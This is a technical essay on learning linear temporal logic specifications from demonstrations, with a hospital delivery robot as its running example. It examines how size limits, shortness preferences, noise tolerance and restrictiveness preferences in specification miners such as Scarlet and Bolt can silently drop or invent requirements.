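As shown earlier, no formula of up to six nodes is equivalent to this rule. A stricter formula of that size can't enforce all three clauses either, if it accepts the demonstrations. It would have to mention scan, wet and deliver. If it mentioned deliver only once, extra deliveries could only help a trace satisfy it or only hurt, and to enforce F deliver they would have to help. Since the formula accepts the demonstration ∅; {scan}; {deliver}, it would then also accept the same run with a delivery at every step, including the step before the scan, which the rule forbids. So it has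 to mention deliver at least twice, which again takes at least seven nodes.

### What a depth limit removes

The robot's rule has a temporal depth of only 1, so a depth limit of 2 does not affect it. But suppose the hospital also wants the robot to deliver each medicine before picking up the next. Roy and Huang use a requirement of this kind as their opening example:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

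It has only seven nodes, two fewer than the robot's rule, but its temporal depth is 3 because U sits inside X and X sits inside G. With a depth limit of 2, no formula of any size can replace it. To see this, compare a good run with a bad one:

- Good: {pickup}; ∅; {deliver}; ∅; {pickup}; ∅; {deliver}
- Bad: {pickup}; ∅; {deliver}; ∅; {pickup}; ∅; {pickup}; ∅; {deliver}

Every formula of depth 2 or less has the same truth value on both runs. At any step, the truth of a depth-1 formula depends only on what is true now, what is true at the next step, and the order in which pickups, deliveries and empty steps first appear from now on. Together, these make up the step's "outlook". The bad run is two steps longer, but every outlook in it also occurs in the good run, and the outlooks first appear in the same order. A second layer of temporal operators depends only on that order and on the outlooks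 of the first two steps, so it can't distinguish the runs.

### Size depends on how one counts

A limit of nine nodes includes the robot's rule only under the counting method used so far, which treats ¬wet as a single node. Neider and Gavran, like Bordais and colleagues, count distinct subformulas, so wet and ¬wet count separately. Some definitions of LTL take only X and U as basic temporal operators. F deliver is then short for "true U deliver", and G ¬wet is short for ¬(true U wet).

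The table applies four counting methods to the robot's rule and to two other formulas that fit all three of the hospital's demonstrations.

| Formula | ¬p is one node | ¬ is its own node | Distinct subformulas | F and G written out with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬deliver ∧ ¬wet) U scan | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| F(scan ∧ X F deliver) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| the robot's rule | 9 | 11 | 10 | 13 |

The formula (¬deliver ∧ ¬wet) U scan is smaller than F(scan ∧ X F deliver) if ¬p counts as one node, larger if negation has its own node, and smaller again if F and G are also written out. The first formula allows the robot to scan the wristband and never deliver anything. The second requires a delivery after a scan, but it also accepts {deliver}; {scan}; {deliver}, in which the robot hands a patient medicine before scanning. A miner that selects the smaller formula would therefore drop a different requirement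 depending on how its designer counts nodes.

Many miners also restrict negation, allowing ¬ only directly in front of a proposition. Mascle and colleagues point out that moving a negation inwards can change a formula's meaning over finite traces, because ¬X a is true on a one-step trace and X ¬a is false. Preserving the meaning requires a weaker version of "next", and the rewritten formula may be longer.

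### Reaching longer formulas

*Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents Scarlet, a tool that reaches longer formulas by leaving out U and never nesting F and G inside each other. Scarlet first builds formulas that describe events in a fixed order, such as F(scan ∧ F deliver), and their counterparts built from G. It then joins the most promising ones with ∧ and ∨. Whenever it finds a smaller formula that fits, it keeps that formula and continues searching, so it can still return an answer if it reaches its time limit.

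Raha and colleagues tested Scarlet on 256 samples generated from eight common formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes per sample. Scarlet timed out on 13 samples. Neider and Gavran's miner timed out on 85 and a third tool, SySLite, on 36, although the researchers had disabled the U operator in both to make the comparison fair. On the 170 samples where all three finished, formulas averaged 3.21 nodes for Scarlet and 3.07 for the other tools. Scarlet also recovered a 14-node formula, F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₅, in under a second on average, then spent the rest of its time searching for a shorter one.

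Leaving out U is a problem for the hospital because Scarlet has no formula equivalent to ¬deliver U scan. Take two traces in which scans and deliveries alternate many times with long gaps between them, one starting with a scan and the other with a delivery. ¬deliver U scan accepts only the first, but any given formula in Scarlet's fragment accepts both or rejects both if the traces are long enough. The nearest natural substitute is F(scan ∧ F deliver), which accepts {deliver}; {scan}; {deliver} even though a delivery comes before the scan.

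Raha and colleagues' example has the same gap. Their office robot must visit the office before the waste container and stay off a wet area. From one good run and three bad ones, they derive F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w, where o is the office, c the container and w the wet area. This formula also accepts a run that visits the container, then the office, then the container again. If somebody labels such a run as bad, Scarlet can still find a formula that fits, because a formula with enough X operators can pick out individual steps of individual traces. Given enough time, Scarlet's search therefore never fails because of the missing operator.

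Bolt, described in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025), keeps the until operator U. It first searches LTLf formulas of up to eight nodes. If none fits, it stops adding temporal operators and only combines the formulas it already has with ∧ and ∨. For this step, only the sample traces each formula accepts matter, so when two formulas accept the same ones, Bolt keeps one and discards the other. This makes the search much faster, but the discarded formula may be the one that classifies unseen traces correctly.

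On 15,595 tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each, Bolt solved 14,374 and Scarlet 11,468. Bathie and colleagues report that Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks and that its formula was no larger on 98%. They also write that Scarlet can't reliably learn formulas of more than 15 nodes. Scarlet solved more tasks than Bolt on two of the ten families. It solved 1,304 of the 1,800 tasks with formulas of the form F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ …, where Bolt solved 1,082, and 23 of the 63 tasks based on the game Nim, where Bolt solved 22. A tool that runs on graphics processors solved more tasks than Bolt, but it uses fewer operators, and Bathie and colleagues caution that it makes little sense to compare formula sizes across different sets of operators.

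Bolt guarantees finding the smallest formula only up to eight nodes. It also never builds a temporal operator with more than seven nodes inside it. This second limit doesn't affect the robot's rule, because each of its clauses is short. But Bolt never builds the obvious formula for "scan within four steps of every pickup", which is a single G containing 13 nodes, including a chain of X operators.

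These comparisons measure speed and formula size. A tool gets full credit for a short formula that fits the labels, even if a different formula generated them. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that miners can now search further, but weak evidence that they recover the intended requirement.

### When the intended formula is out of reach

If the limit excludes the intended formula, the miner may find no formula that fits the demonstrations, in which case the user can see the failure and raise the limit. The miner may instead return a wrong formula that fits, and the user can't tell from the result that it is wrong.

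With demonstrations alone, some formula always fits. Labelled traces can reveal the problem, but arbitrary ones often don't. Raha and colleagues note that when researchers draw traces at random and label them using a known formula, a much smaller formula can often separate the good traces from the bad. Even the three rejected traces in the first robot example, each of which broke exactly one clause, did not rule out the five-node formula G(¬wet ∧ F deliver).

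Rejected traces that differ from a good run in a single entry are far more revealing. Suppose the hospital rejects these four:

| Good run | Rejected run | What any fitting formula must do |
|---|---|---|
| {scan}; ∅; {deliver} | {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} | mention wet |
| {scan}; ∅; {deliver} | ∅; ∅; {deliver} | mention scan |
| {scan}; ∅; {deliver} | {scan}; ∅; ∅ | mention deliver so that adding a delivery can help |
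| ∅; {scan}; {deliver} | {deliver}; {scan}; {deliver} | mention deliver so that adding a delivery can hurt |

A single mention of deliver can't both help and hurt, so any fitting formula needs at least four leaves and seven nodes. A miner limited to six nodes finds no fitting formula, and the hospital learns from four rejected runs that the limit is too low. The two runs in the depth example likewise show that a depth limit of 2 is too low.

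Raising the limit only when no formula fits can end the search too early, because a wrong formula may fit at a lower limit than the right one needs. Roy and Huang's miner follows a similar policy when it uses hints to narrow its search. When they deliberately gave it wrong hints about the type of requirement, it ended with a wrong formula in 26 of 100 runs, even though it chose which traces to have labelled. In their other experiments, they set the size limit one above the target's known size. The hospital staff can't do that, because they have never written their rule as a formula and don't know how many nodes it needs.

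## Preferring the shortest formula that fits

The hospital can treat size as a preference instead of a restriction, so it doesn't have to guess how many nodes its rule needs. A miner can try every formula of one node, then two, then three, and stop at the first size where some formula fits the labels.

### Searching one size at a time

Neider and Gavran run this search with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula of ordinary propositional logic, or proves that there are none. For each size n, their algorithm builds a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size n fits the sample. It uses two groups of variables:

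- The structure variables record which proposition or operator sits at each of the n nodes, and which nodes are its children.
- The value variables record, for every trace, node and step, whether the part of the formula rooted at that node holds at that step.

Constraints link the two groups. For instance, if a node is labeled F, it is true at a step exactly when its child is true at that step or a later one. The top node must also be true at the first step of every good trace and false at the first step of every bad one.

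With n = 2, the solver can try deliver at node 1 and F at node 2. On the trace {scan}; ∅; {deliver}, node 1 is false, false, true, and node 2 is true, true, true. Node 2 is the top node and is true at the first step, so the formula accepts the trace.

If the solver finds a solution, the algorithm reads the LTL formula off the structure variables. Otherwise it adds one to n and tries again. If no trace has both labels, the loop ends, because once n is large enough there is a formula that fits by encoding the whole sample. The result is a smallest fitting formula, counting distinct subformulas, because every smaller size has already failed.

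Several smallest formulas may fit, and the algorithm returns whichever one the solver finds. Suppose the hospital has its three demonstrations and rejects one run in which the robot stands idle, ∅; ∅; ∅. F deliver and F scan both fit, and no smaller formula does. F deliver lets the robot skip the scan, and F scan lets it keep the medicine. Neider and Gavran impose no preference between such formulas and leave the question to future work. Their algorithm can produce further fitting formulas on request, so a careful user would see both. But the user would have to go through all the shorter formulas that fit before reaching the intended rule.

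### Readability

Neider and Gavran say they search for a smallest formula because they believe people understand small formulas more easily than large ones. They don't test this on readers. If they are right, a short rule would be desirable, but that isn't evidence that the hospital's rule is short. For example, F deliver is very easy to read, but it doesn't mention wet floors.

Preferring the shortest formula makes more sense when the user wants to explain a difference. Neider and Gavran applied their algorithm to Apache Zookeeper, software that helps machines in a network coordinate. The machines elect a leader by exchanging messages, but sometimes commit to different leaders. The researchers took 20 message orderings from an election that failed this way and 20 from one that succeeded. The algorithm returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that machine 1 committed to a leader before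 any message from machine 2 reached it.

That clue is helpful to an engineer, who needs one telling difference, not a full description of how elections should work. But the researchers had to leave some information out of the propositions, because otherwise the algorithm could have returned the obvious formula, that the machines had committed to different leaders.

### What the Occam bound guarantees

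In learning theory, *Occam's razor* (1987) showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data yields a fast way to learn hypotheses that probably make few errors on new data.

The simplest version of the argument uses only counting. Suppose we draw m traces independently at random and label them correctly. A formula's error is the probability that it mislabels another trace drawn the same way.

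1. A formula with error above ε fits one random trace with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. If the miner can return |H| different formulas, the probability that at least one formula with error above ε fits all m traces is below |H| × e^(−εm).
3. This probability is at most δ once m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ).

Li, Tromp and Vitányi state this bound in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* for any learner whose answer fits the sample. For the robot's roughly 161,000 formulas of up to six nodes, setting ε and δ to 0.05 gives m = 300. So, with at least 95% probability, every formula of up to six nodes that fits 300 random traces mislabels at most 5% of traces drawn the same way. For the 192 million formulas of up to nine nodes, m rises only to 442, because it depends on the logarithm of |H|.

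This guarantee does not favour the shortest formula. With 442 traces, the robot's nine-node rule gets the same guarantee as any two-node formula that fits. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues likewise show in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a learner doesn't have to find the simplest hypothesis, only one significantly simpler than the data.

The proof doesn't depend on the formulas being short either. The same bound would hold for a list of 161,000 enormous formulas, provided the list was written before seeing any traces. The note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also disputes the idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor.

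Another version of the bound uses length directly and needs no size limit. If the intended rule takes s bits to write and the learner never returns a longer one, the learner needs the larger of (2/ε) × ln(1/δ) and (2 ln 2) × s/ε traces. Three propositions, their negations and seven operators make 13 symbols, so four bits per node are enough and the robot's rule takes 36 bits. The bound is then about 1,000 traces. A wasteful code of eight bits per node would raise it to about 2,000, although the miner would return the same formula. Li and colleagues object to the bound's dependence on how the hypotheses are encoded.

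The more serious limitation for a specification is that "error" here means the share of runs the formula misclassifies, so a formula can omit a rarely broken part of the rule and still have a low error. Suppose that one recorded run in 1,000 breaks the hospital's rule only by crossing wet floor. The six-node formula F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) then has an error of 0.1%, well within the permitted 5%. A sample of 300 traces has a 74% chance of containing no such run, in which case this formula fits the whole sample.

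If a planner given the formula picks the quickest route and that route crosses a puddle, the robot may break the hospital's rule on every trip. The bound still holds, because it covers only traces drawn in the same way as the sample, and a planner chooses its routes differently. If the hospital records only good runs, even the formula "true" meets the guarantee perfectly.

### Description length as a prior

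A designer can also favour short formulas by giving each b-bit formula a prior probability proportional to 2^(−b). At four bits per node, each extra node makes a formula 16 times less probable. Adding the wet-floor clause "∧ G ¬wet" takes three nodes, so it makes a formula 4,096 times less probable before any data are seen. This ratio stays the same as long as the formulas with and without the clause agree on the label of every run. A single run correctly labelled bad, whose only fault is crossing a puddle, rules out the formula without the clause.

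Some preference for shorter formulas is unavoidable. The probabilities of infinitely many formulas must add up to 1, so only finitely many can be above any given level, and almost all long formulas must fall below it. But this doesn't determine how quickly probability should fall with length, or which requirements should be expressible in short formulas.

A prior over specifications is a claim about what people want. This one implies that, among hospitals that want medicine delivered after a scan, those that don't mind robots driving through puddles outnumber the others by 4,096 to 1, which is surely false. The ratio comes from the notation, and it would be much smaller in a language with a single symbol for "never wet".

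Li and colleagues try to remove the dependence on notation by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed constant, which hardly matters for large objects. But the wet-floor clause takes only 12 bits in the four-bit code, and the constant can easily exceed that.

### How a clause disappears

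None of these arguments shows that the shortest fitting formula is the intended one. In a common situation, it provably isn't.

Let the intended rule φ be a conjunction of two or more clauses, c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ, and assume every label is correct. Suppose that, for some clause cᵢ, every bad trace in the sample violates at least one of the other clauses. Let φ′ be φ with cᵢ deleted.

- Every good trace satisfies all the clauses of φ, so it satisfies φ′.
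- Every bad trace breaks a clause that is still in φ′, so φ′ rejects it.
- φ′ is shorter than φ, because it lacks the nodes of cᵢ and one ∧.

So φ′ fits the sample and is shorter than φ, and a learner that returns a shortest fitting formula never returns φ. If φ is the shortest way to express the rule, the learner never returns an equivalent formula either, because they are all longer than φ′.

We call a bad trace a witness for a clause if it breaks only that clause. The learner can return the full rule only if the sample contains a witness for every clause.

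In the robot example, deleting any one clause from the hospital's rule leaves a formula with five or six nodes, while every formula equivalent to the full rule has at least seven. So if even one clause lacks a witness, a shorter formula fits the demonstrations, and the learner can't return the rule or any formula equivalent to it.

Suppose the hospital collects its bad runs from occasions when the robot got stuck:

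- {scan}
- {wet}; {scan}; ∅
- ∅; ∅; ∅

None of these runs includes a delivery, so F deliver rejects all three. It also accepts the three demonstrations, and no other formula of one or two nodes does both. The learner therefore returns F deliver, which lets the robot cross puddles and hand over medicine without scanning. Recording more stuck runs would not help, because F deliver would reject those too. The second run does cross wet floor, but F deliver already rejects it for the missing delivery, so the learner does not need G ¬wet to exclude it.

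The converse fails, because a witness for every clause does not guarantee the full rule. The three rejected traces in the first robot example, {scan}, {deliver}; {scan} and {scan}; {wet}; {deliver}, are witnesses for the three clauses. Yet a formula of only four nodes agrees with all six labels:

¬deliver ∧ X ¬wet

The formula requires that the robot not deliver at the first step, and that a second step exist and be dry. A smallest-formula learner would return this formula or another equally short. The witnesses exclude every formula made by deleting clauses from the rule, but not unrelated formulas that happen to fit the sample.

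A similar problem arises in learning a conjunction of simple yes-or-no facts. Li and colleagues describe a method by David Haussler that uses only the bad examples to choose a small set of facts that together rule them all out. The method can omit a fact that belongs to the true rule if other facts already rule out the same bad examples.

The standard method instead starts with every fact and its negation and deletes only those that a good example contradicts. It may keep facts that hold in the good examples only by coincidence, but it never deletes one that belongs to the rule.

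Li and colleagues argue that Haussler's method often needs more examples than the standard method, contrary to common belief among researchers. They consider a rule that uses all but √n of n available facts, such as 90 out of 100. The length-based bound grows in proportion to n for both methods, whereas their own bound for the standard method grows only with √n. This undermines the assumption that the shorter conjunction must be more accurate, but it doesn't prove that Haussler's method does worse, because the bounds are only upper limits on the number of examples needed.

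### Allowing for wrong labels

An exact learner can't delete a clause if even one trace requires it. Real labels contain mistakes, and an exact learner has to fit those too. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, point out that fitting these mistakes often produces complicated formulas. Their algorithm instead looks for the smallest formula that mislabels at most a chosen fraction κ of the traces.

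The algorithm uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard constraint and maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The rules for building and evaluating a formula are hard constraints, and the labels are soft ones. The algorithm raises n until the labels that the formula gets right carry at least 1 − κ of the total weight. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), an overview of the method, notes that with κ = 0 this becomes Neider and Gavran's problem. Neider and Roy think that almost any miner built on a constraint solver could be changed in the same way.

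Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from common LTL patterns, then made a noisy copy of each by flipping up to 5% of its labels. Each run had a 15-minute time limit. The table gives the average formula size, with the number of timeouts in brackets.

| Labels | Exact learner | κ = 5% | κ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | 3.76 (36) | 2.86 (27) | 2.59 (26) |
| up to 5% flipped | 5.96 (124) | 2.95 (87) | 2.54 (40) |

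Tolerance is attractive because, as the second row shows, the exact learner failed on most of the noisy samples and found long formulas for the rest. The averages are only roughly comparable, because each setting timed out on different samples. But on any one sample, the tolerant formula is never larger than the exact one.

The first row deserves more suspicion because all its labels are correct. The exact learner returns the smallest formula that agrees with every label, so any smaller formula from the tolerant learner must contradict at least one correct label. Gaglione and colleagues measured running time and formula size, but not whether the learner recovered the formula that generated the labels, so their results don't show how often the smaller formula left out a real requirement.

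Suppose the hospital labels 100 of the robot's runs correctly, 80 as good and 20 as bad. In four of the bad runs, the only fault is a wet step. F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) mislabels exactly those four, an error of 4%. If the hospital allows any error below 5%, the learner accepts this six-node formula, treating its only evidence for the wet-floor clause as noise, and stops before reaching the nine-node rule, which makes no errors.

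In general, deleting a clause mislabels only that clause's witnesses. With m traces and an allowed error below κ, each clause therefore needs at least κ × m witnesses to be safe from deletion. Recording more runs doesn't help if the proportions stay the same. With 10,000 runs, for example, the learner could discard 400 witnesses. The requirements most at risk are those that people rarely break, even though breaking them can be dangerous.

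Random labelling mistakes would probably be spread across different kinds of run, but these four all involve a puddle. The error rate only counts mistakes, so it doesn't reflect this pattern.

An unbalanced sample makes the problem worse. Gaglione and colleagues give an example with one good trace and 99 bad ones, where the formula "false" classifies 99% of the traces correctly. The hospital is more likely to have the reverse, say 97 good runs and three bad ones. The formula "true" then has an error of 3%, so a learner that tolerates 5% error can return it.

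Weighting the traces can help keep the learner from dropping the clause. In a variant of their method that builds decision trees, Gaglione and colleagues give the good traces half the total weight and the bad traces the other half. In the robot's sample of 100, each bad run would then count for 2.5%, so the four puddle runs would together count for 10%, and the learner would keep the clause. But if the hospital had 80 bad runs, only four of them puddle runs, those four would together count for 2.5%, and the learner could drop the clause again.

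### Allowing for wrong entries in the traces

Sometimes a recording is labeled correctly but contains errors, for instance because a sensor failed. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes address this case in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*. As described earlier, their method requires a formula to accept at least one trace in the group around each good recording and reject at least one in the group around each bad recording. The method then looks for a smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the groups.

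This freedom, combined with a preference for short formulas, can remove a requirement even when κ is zero. If each of the robot's three demonstrations and three witnesses may contain one wrong entry, the single proposition deliver, which requires a delivery at the first step, fits all six groups. Adding a delivery to the first step of a good run changes only one entry. Among the bad runs, only {deliver}; {scan} starts with a delivery, and removing it also takes one change. The learner can therefore return a one-node formula that all three demonstrations, as recorded, violate. This is especially easy with short traces, because one entry is a large part of each trace.

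Fahim and colleagues tested their method on an air-conditioning controller. The rule behind the labels was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac): whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. They corrupted the traces in four different ways and set κ to 25%. In three of the four cases, their method returned

G(ac → occupied)

This formula has four nodes, compared with seven in the original. It reverses the direction of the rule, as the researchers acknowledge, and it doesn't mention heat. A controller that never turns the air conditioning on satisfies it, however hot the room gets.

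The competing method, the MaxSAT learner of Gaglione and colleagues, did no better. It returned formulas such as X hot, which requires only that the room be hot at the second step. When the researchers required it to mention ac and occupied, it came closer to the original rule, but none of its four formulas included "hot", which it was not required to mention.

They then tried six common patterns, with κ between 14% and 25%. From traces labelled with G ¬x₀, their method returned ¬x₀, which weakens a ban on x₀ at every step to a ban at the first step only. From traces labelled with F x₀, it returned x₀, which strengthens "at some point" to "at the first step". In both cases, leaving out the temporal operator made the formula one node shorter.

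Fahim and colleagues judge their formulas closer to the originals than those of the other learners, but call the results preliminary. They compared the formulas by inspection and plan to measure the distance between them in future work. All ten cases combined corrupted traces with a misclassification allowance of at least 14%, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from the faulty entries and how much came from letting a short formula ignore part of the sample.

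## Preferring the most restrictive formula that fits

Given only demonstrations, a miner that prefers short formulas returns "true". Rejected runs would rule that answer out, but they can be hard to obtain. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* points out that recording one may mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. Without rejected runs, a miner needs another way to avoid "true", and the obvious one is to prefer more restrictive formulas. If two formulas both accept every demonstration, the miner picks the one that rejects more of the other possible runs.

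### The tightest formula of a given size

This preference can't work alone, because the tightest fitting formula is the list of the demonstrations, which forbids every other run. The researchers therefore combine it with a size limit, as Avellaneda and Petrenko had done in 2018 for finite automata. Their miner has to return a formula φ that meets three conditions:

1. φ accepts every demonstration.
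2. φ has size at most n.
3. No formula that meets the first two conditions strictly implies φ.

One formula strictly implies another if it forbids everything the other forbids and at least one more trace. A formula that meets the conditions is called language-minimal. It cannot be tightened within the size limit, but it need not accept the fewest traces. Several very different formulas can therefore qualify, and the miner returns only one. For example, if the hospital robot also never used the lift in the logged demonstrations, both G ¬wet and G ¬lift are language-minimal for n = 2, and the miner may return either.

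Unlike shortness, language-minimality can identify the intended rule from enough varied good runs, without any bad ones, if the rule is within the size limit. Only finitely many other formulas are within that limit, and for each one that forbids some good run, the hospital could record such a run. Once it has recorded one for each, every formula within the limit that fits the recorded runs permits everything the intended rule permits. The intended rule is then the most restrictive one left, so the miner must return it or an equivalent formula. The argument needs the size limit, since Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can do the same for LTLf as a whole.

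### Searching with invented bad traces

The researchers give two search methods. The first, which they call counterexample-guided, starts with "true" as its best formula so far. A constraint solver then proposes another formula within the size limit that accepts all the demonstrations, and the program compares the two:

- If they mean the same, the program adds the proposal to a list of formulas to skip.
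- If the proposal is strictly tighter, it becomes the new best formula. The program finds a trace that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects, and later proposals must reject that trace too.
- In any other case, the proposal accepts some trace that the best formula rejects. The program finds one, and later proposals must reject it.

The search ends when the solver has nothing left to propose.

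The program treats the traces it finds as bad examples, although nobody has judged them. Suppose the robot's best formula so far is F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan), and the solver proposes G F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan), which also requires the run to end on a delivery. The proposal is more restrictive and fits all three demonstrations. The program may then pick {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ as a trace to reject, although the hospital would accept it.

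The second method makes the solver look for a trace that the best formula accepts and the proposal rejects, which excludes equivalent and looser proposals from the start. In theory this trace might have to be extremely long. Capping it at eight steps removed the guarantee of a language-minimal result but made the search 174% faster on average.

They tested both methods on 12 formulas built from the common patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. For each formula, they generated 10,000 traces that satisfy it and limited the learned formula to ten distinct subformulas. The faster method returned a formula at least as strict as the original in five cases, and the slower one in three. In the other seven and nine cases, the learned formula permits something the original forbids, so the method dropped a constraint despite preferring strict formulas. Two of the originals, as written, have 17 and 19 distinct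 subformulas, so the limit may explain the failures on those two. Spurious constraints can also make a learned formula stricter than the original, so the successes are less informative than they look.

The researchers also mined traces from a simulated unmanned aircraft. One learned formula meant that the aircraft either always glides or never does, and another meant that every change in yaw comes with a change in roll. Both summarise the recorded flights well, but the first, if used as a requirement, would prevent a planner from cutting the thrust partway through a flight.

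### How an accident crowds out a requirement

The hospital's rule, F deliver ∧ G ¬wet ∧ (¬deliver U scan), has nine nodes. Even with n = 9, a language-minimal miner can't return it from the three demonstrations, because this formula also has nine nodes:

G(¬wet ∧ F deliver) ∧ (¬deliver U scan)

It enforces all three of the hospital's requirements and adds the familiar spurious rule that every run must end on a delivery.

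A worse outcome is possible if the log records more than it needs to. Suppose it includes both lift and horn (the robot sounds its horn), and neither occurs in the demonstrations. Another nine-node formula then fits:

G(¬wet ∧ ¬lift ∧ ¬horn ∧ F deliver)

This formula leaves out the scan. Either it or some tighter formula within the limit is language-minimal. But no nine-node formula can enforce both the scanning rule and everything this formula enforces, because it would have to contain wet, lift, horn and scan once each and, for the reason given earlier, deliver twice. Joining these six occurrences takes five two-place operators, which makes at least 11 nodes. So the miner can return a formula that bans the lift and the horn but lets the robot hand over medicine before scanning the wristband.

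The size limit was large enough for a formula containing everything the hospital wanted. But two coincidental patterns in the recordings took up the space needed for the scanning rule, because the third condition does not distinguish such patterns from real requirements. Raising the limit would make room for the scanning rule, but also for more coincidental patterns, and at 78 nodes the miner could return a formula that lists the demonstrations.

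### Letting restrictiveness earn support

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues apply the size principle, from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts, and use no size limit. If each example is a random draw from the outcomes a hypothesis allows, a hypothesis that allows K outcomes gives each a probability of 1/K. Suppose one rule allows 1,000 routes and a stricter one allows 100 of those. A run that satisfies both favours the stricter rule by 10 to 1, and three such runs favour it by 1,000 to 1, because under the looser rule all three would be unlikely to fall among the same 100 routes.

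Counting the allowed outcomes requires knowledge of the environment and the demonstrator. As a substitute, the researchers count the clauses in the formula. They treat each clause as a coin flip, so that a formula with N clauses is satisfied by chance once in 2^N times. If a demonstration satisfies both φ₁, with N₁ clauses, and φ₂, with N₂, then

P(demonstration | φ₁) / P(demonstration | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

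Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the support it gives.

Counting clauses is a crude substitute for counting the traces a formula allows. Of all possible four-step traces, G ¬wet allows 1 in 16 and F deliver allows 15 in 16, yet each counts as one doubling. Clauses can also overlap. A fixed sequence of five subtasks contains ten pairwise orders, so it gains a factor of 1,024 from each demonstration, although five subtasks can be done in only 120 different sequences. Counting clauses therefore favours long chains more than counting traces would.

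The prior also favors restrictive formulas, because it includes each candidate "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. A simplicity prior would instead favor leaving clauses out. The odds for each clause are therefore 4 to 1 before any data, which is equivalent to two demonstrations that satisfy it. Each such demonstration doubles the odds, so after n of them the odds are 4 × 2^n to 1. If someone lists "not in the lift" as a candidate, three demonstrations that avoid the lift raise the odds of a ban to 32 to 1.

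### What the simulations found

Shah and colleagues compared this likelihood with one that gives the same support to every formula a demonstration satisfies, however restrictive. In the test, a simulated agent had to visit four points in a fixed order and avoid five threats. The second likelihood did worse, and the researchers report that it favoured simple, uninformative formulas.

The paper's settings suggest a slightly different explanation. The task has nine optional clauses, one for each threat and each point. Under the rival likelihood, a clause that every demonstration satisfies keeps a probability of 0.8 however many demonstrations there are, so the probability of the complete formula, with all nine clauses, stays at 0.8⁹, or 13%. Under the size principle, that probability reaches 93% after five demonstrations and 99.8% after ten. The prior already leans towards including clauses,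 so the rival's weakness is mainly that it never concentrates on the complete formula. Consistent with this, the paper reports that as demonstrations accumulated, the number of different formulas still under consideration fell with the size principle but not with the rival.

The other simulations varied how much order the task required. When three of five points had a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true rule among the five most probable formulas. When none had a fixed order, the true rule was the most probable formula after ten demonstrations. In this last test, the forest prior on orders, which favours longer chains, produced more unwanted orders. It also failed to recover the exact rule from 30 demonstrations of the four-point task, while the prior based on sets of chains succeeded.

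A preference for strict formulas also lets a miner reject bad runs without having seen any. In the air-combat exercises, the researchers trained their model only on successful missions, then tested it on failures and on successes it had not seen. It caught 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures for the three mission objectives. A transformer, a type of neural network, trained on the same successes classified every mission as a success. But on the first objective the transformer scored higher overall (0.50 against 0.44) on a measure that penalises both accepting failures and rejecting successes, so the stricter model must also have rejected some successful missions. The data include only 24 missions, so these figures are imprecise.

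### The fork and the spoon

Shah and colleagues also had six people set a dinner table, 71 times in all. The true rule was to keep both hands away from a centrepiece, place every item the menu called for, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the prior based on sets of chains, this rule was always among the five most probable formulas. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula added a clause to the true rule, requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. Four demonstrations violated that clause.

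The size principle alone would give a formula no support from a demonstration that violates it. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assign such a demonstration a value ε, chosen so that one violation cancels the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations:

ε = 4 × log 2 × (number of possible clauses)

The dinner table has 37 possible clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the items and 28 for pairs of items), so ε is about 103. This may explain the fork clause, depending on how one reads the formula.

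The log 2 suggests that ε is a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood. If so, each violation multiplies the likelihood by 2^(−148). The demonstrations that satisfy the fork clause multiply the likelihood by 2^67, but the four violations multiply it by 2^(−592), so the clause should have lost by a wide margin.

But the published likelihood uses ε where a satisfied formula would have 2^N. The true rule has 12 clauses, counting "large plate before bowl", so each demonstration that satisfies it has a weight of 4,096. A demonstration that violates the longer formula has a weight of about 103, roughly 40 times less. Four violations then lower the longer formula's likelihood relative to the true rule by a factor of about 2.5 million, but 67 doublings raise it by a factor of more than 10²⁰, so the formula with the fork clause is still strongly preferred. This reading matches the result, but the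 researchers are very unlikely to have meant it, because a six-clause formula would get more weight from a demonstration that violates it (103) than from one that satisfies it (64).

The stated penalty alone therefore does not explain the result. The program may have used the second version, or its random search of 10,000 samples may have missed a more probable formula.

The paper's main result, a similarity of over 90% between learned and true rules, wouldn't reveal such a problem. Similarity is the number of clauses that two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. Adding the fork clause to the true rule gives 12/13 and deleting the clause that protects the centrepiece gives 11/12, both about 92%.

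### Whether extra orders do harm

Shah and colleagues write that extra ordering constraints "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors." This is true for a planner that can satisfy the whole learned formula. If the formula contains every real requirement plus a few accidental ones, any run that satisfies it is acceptable.

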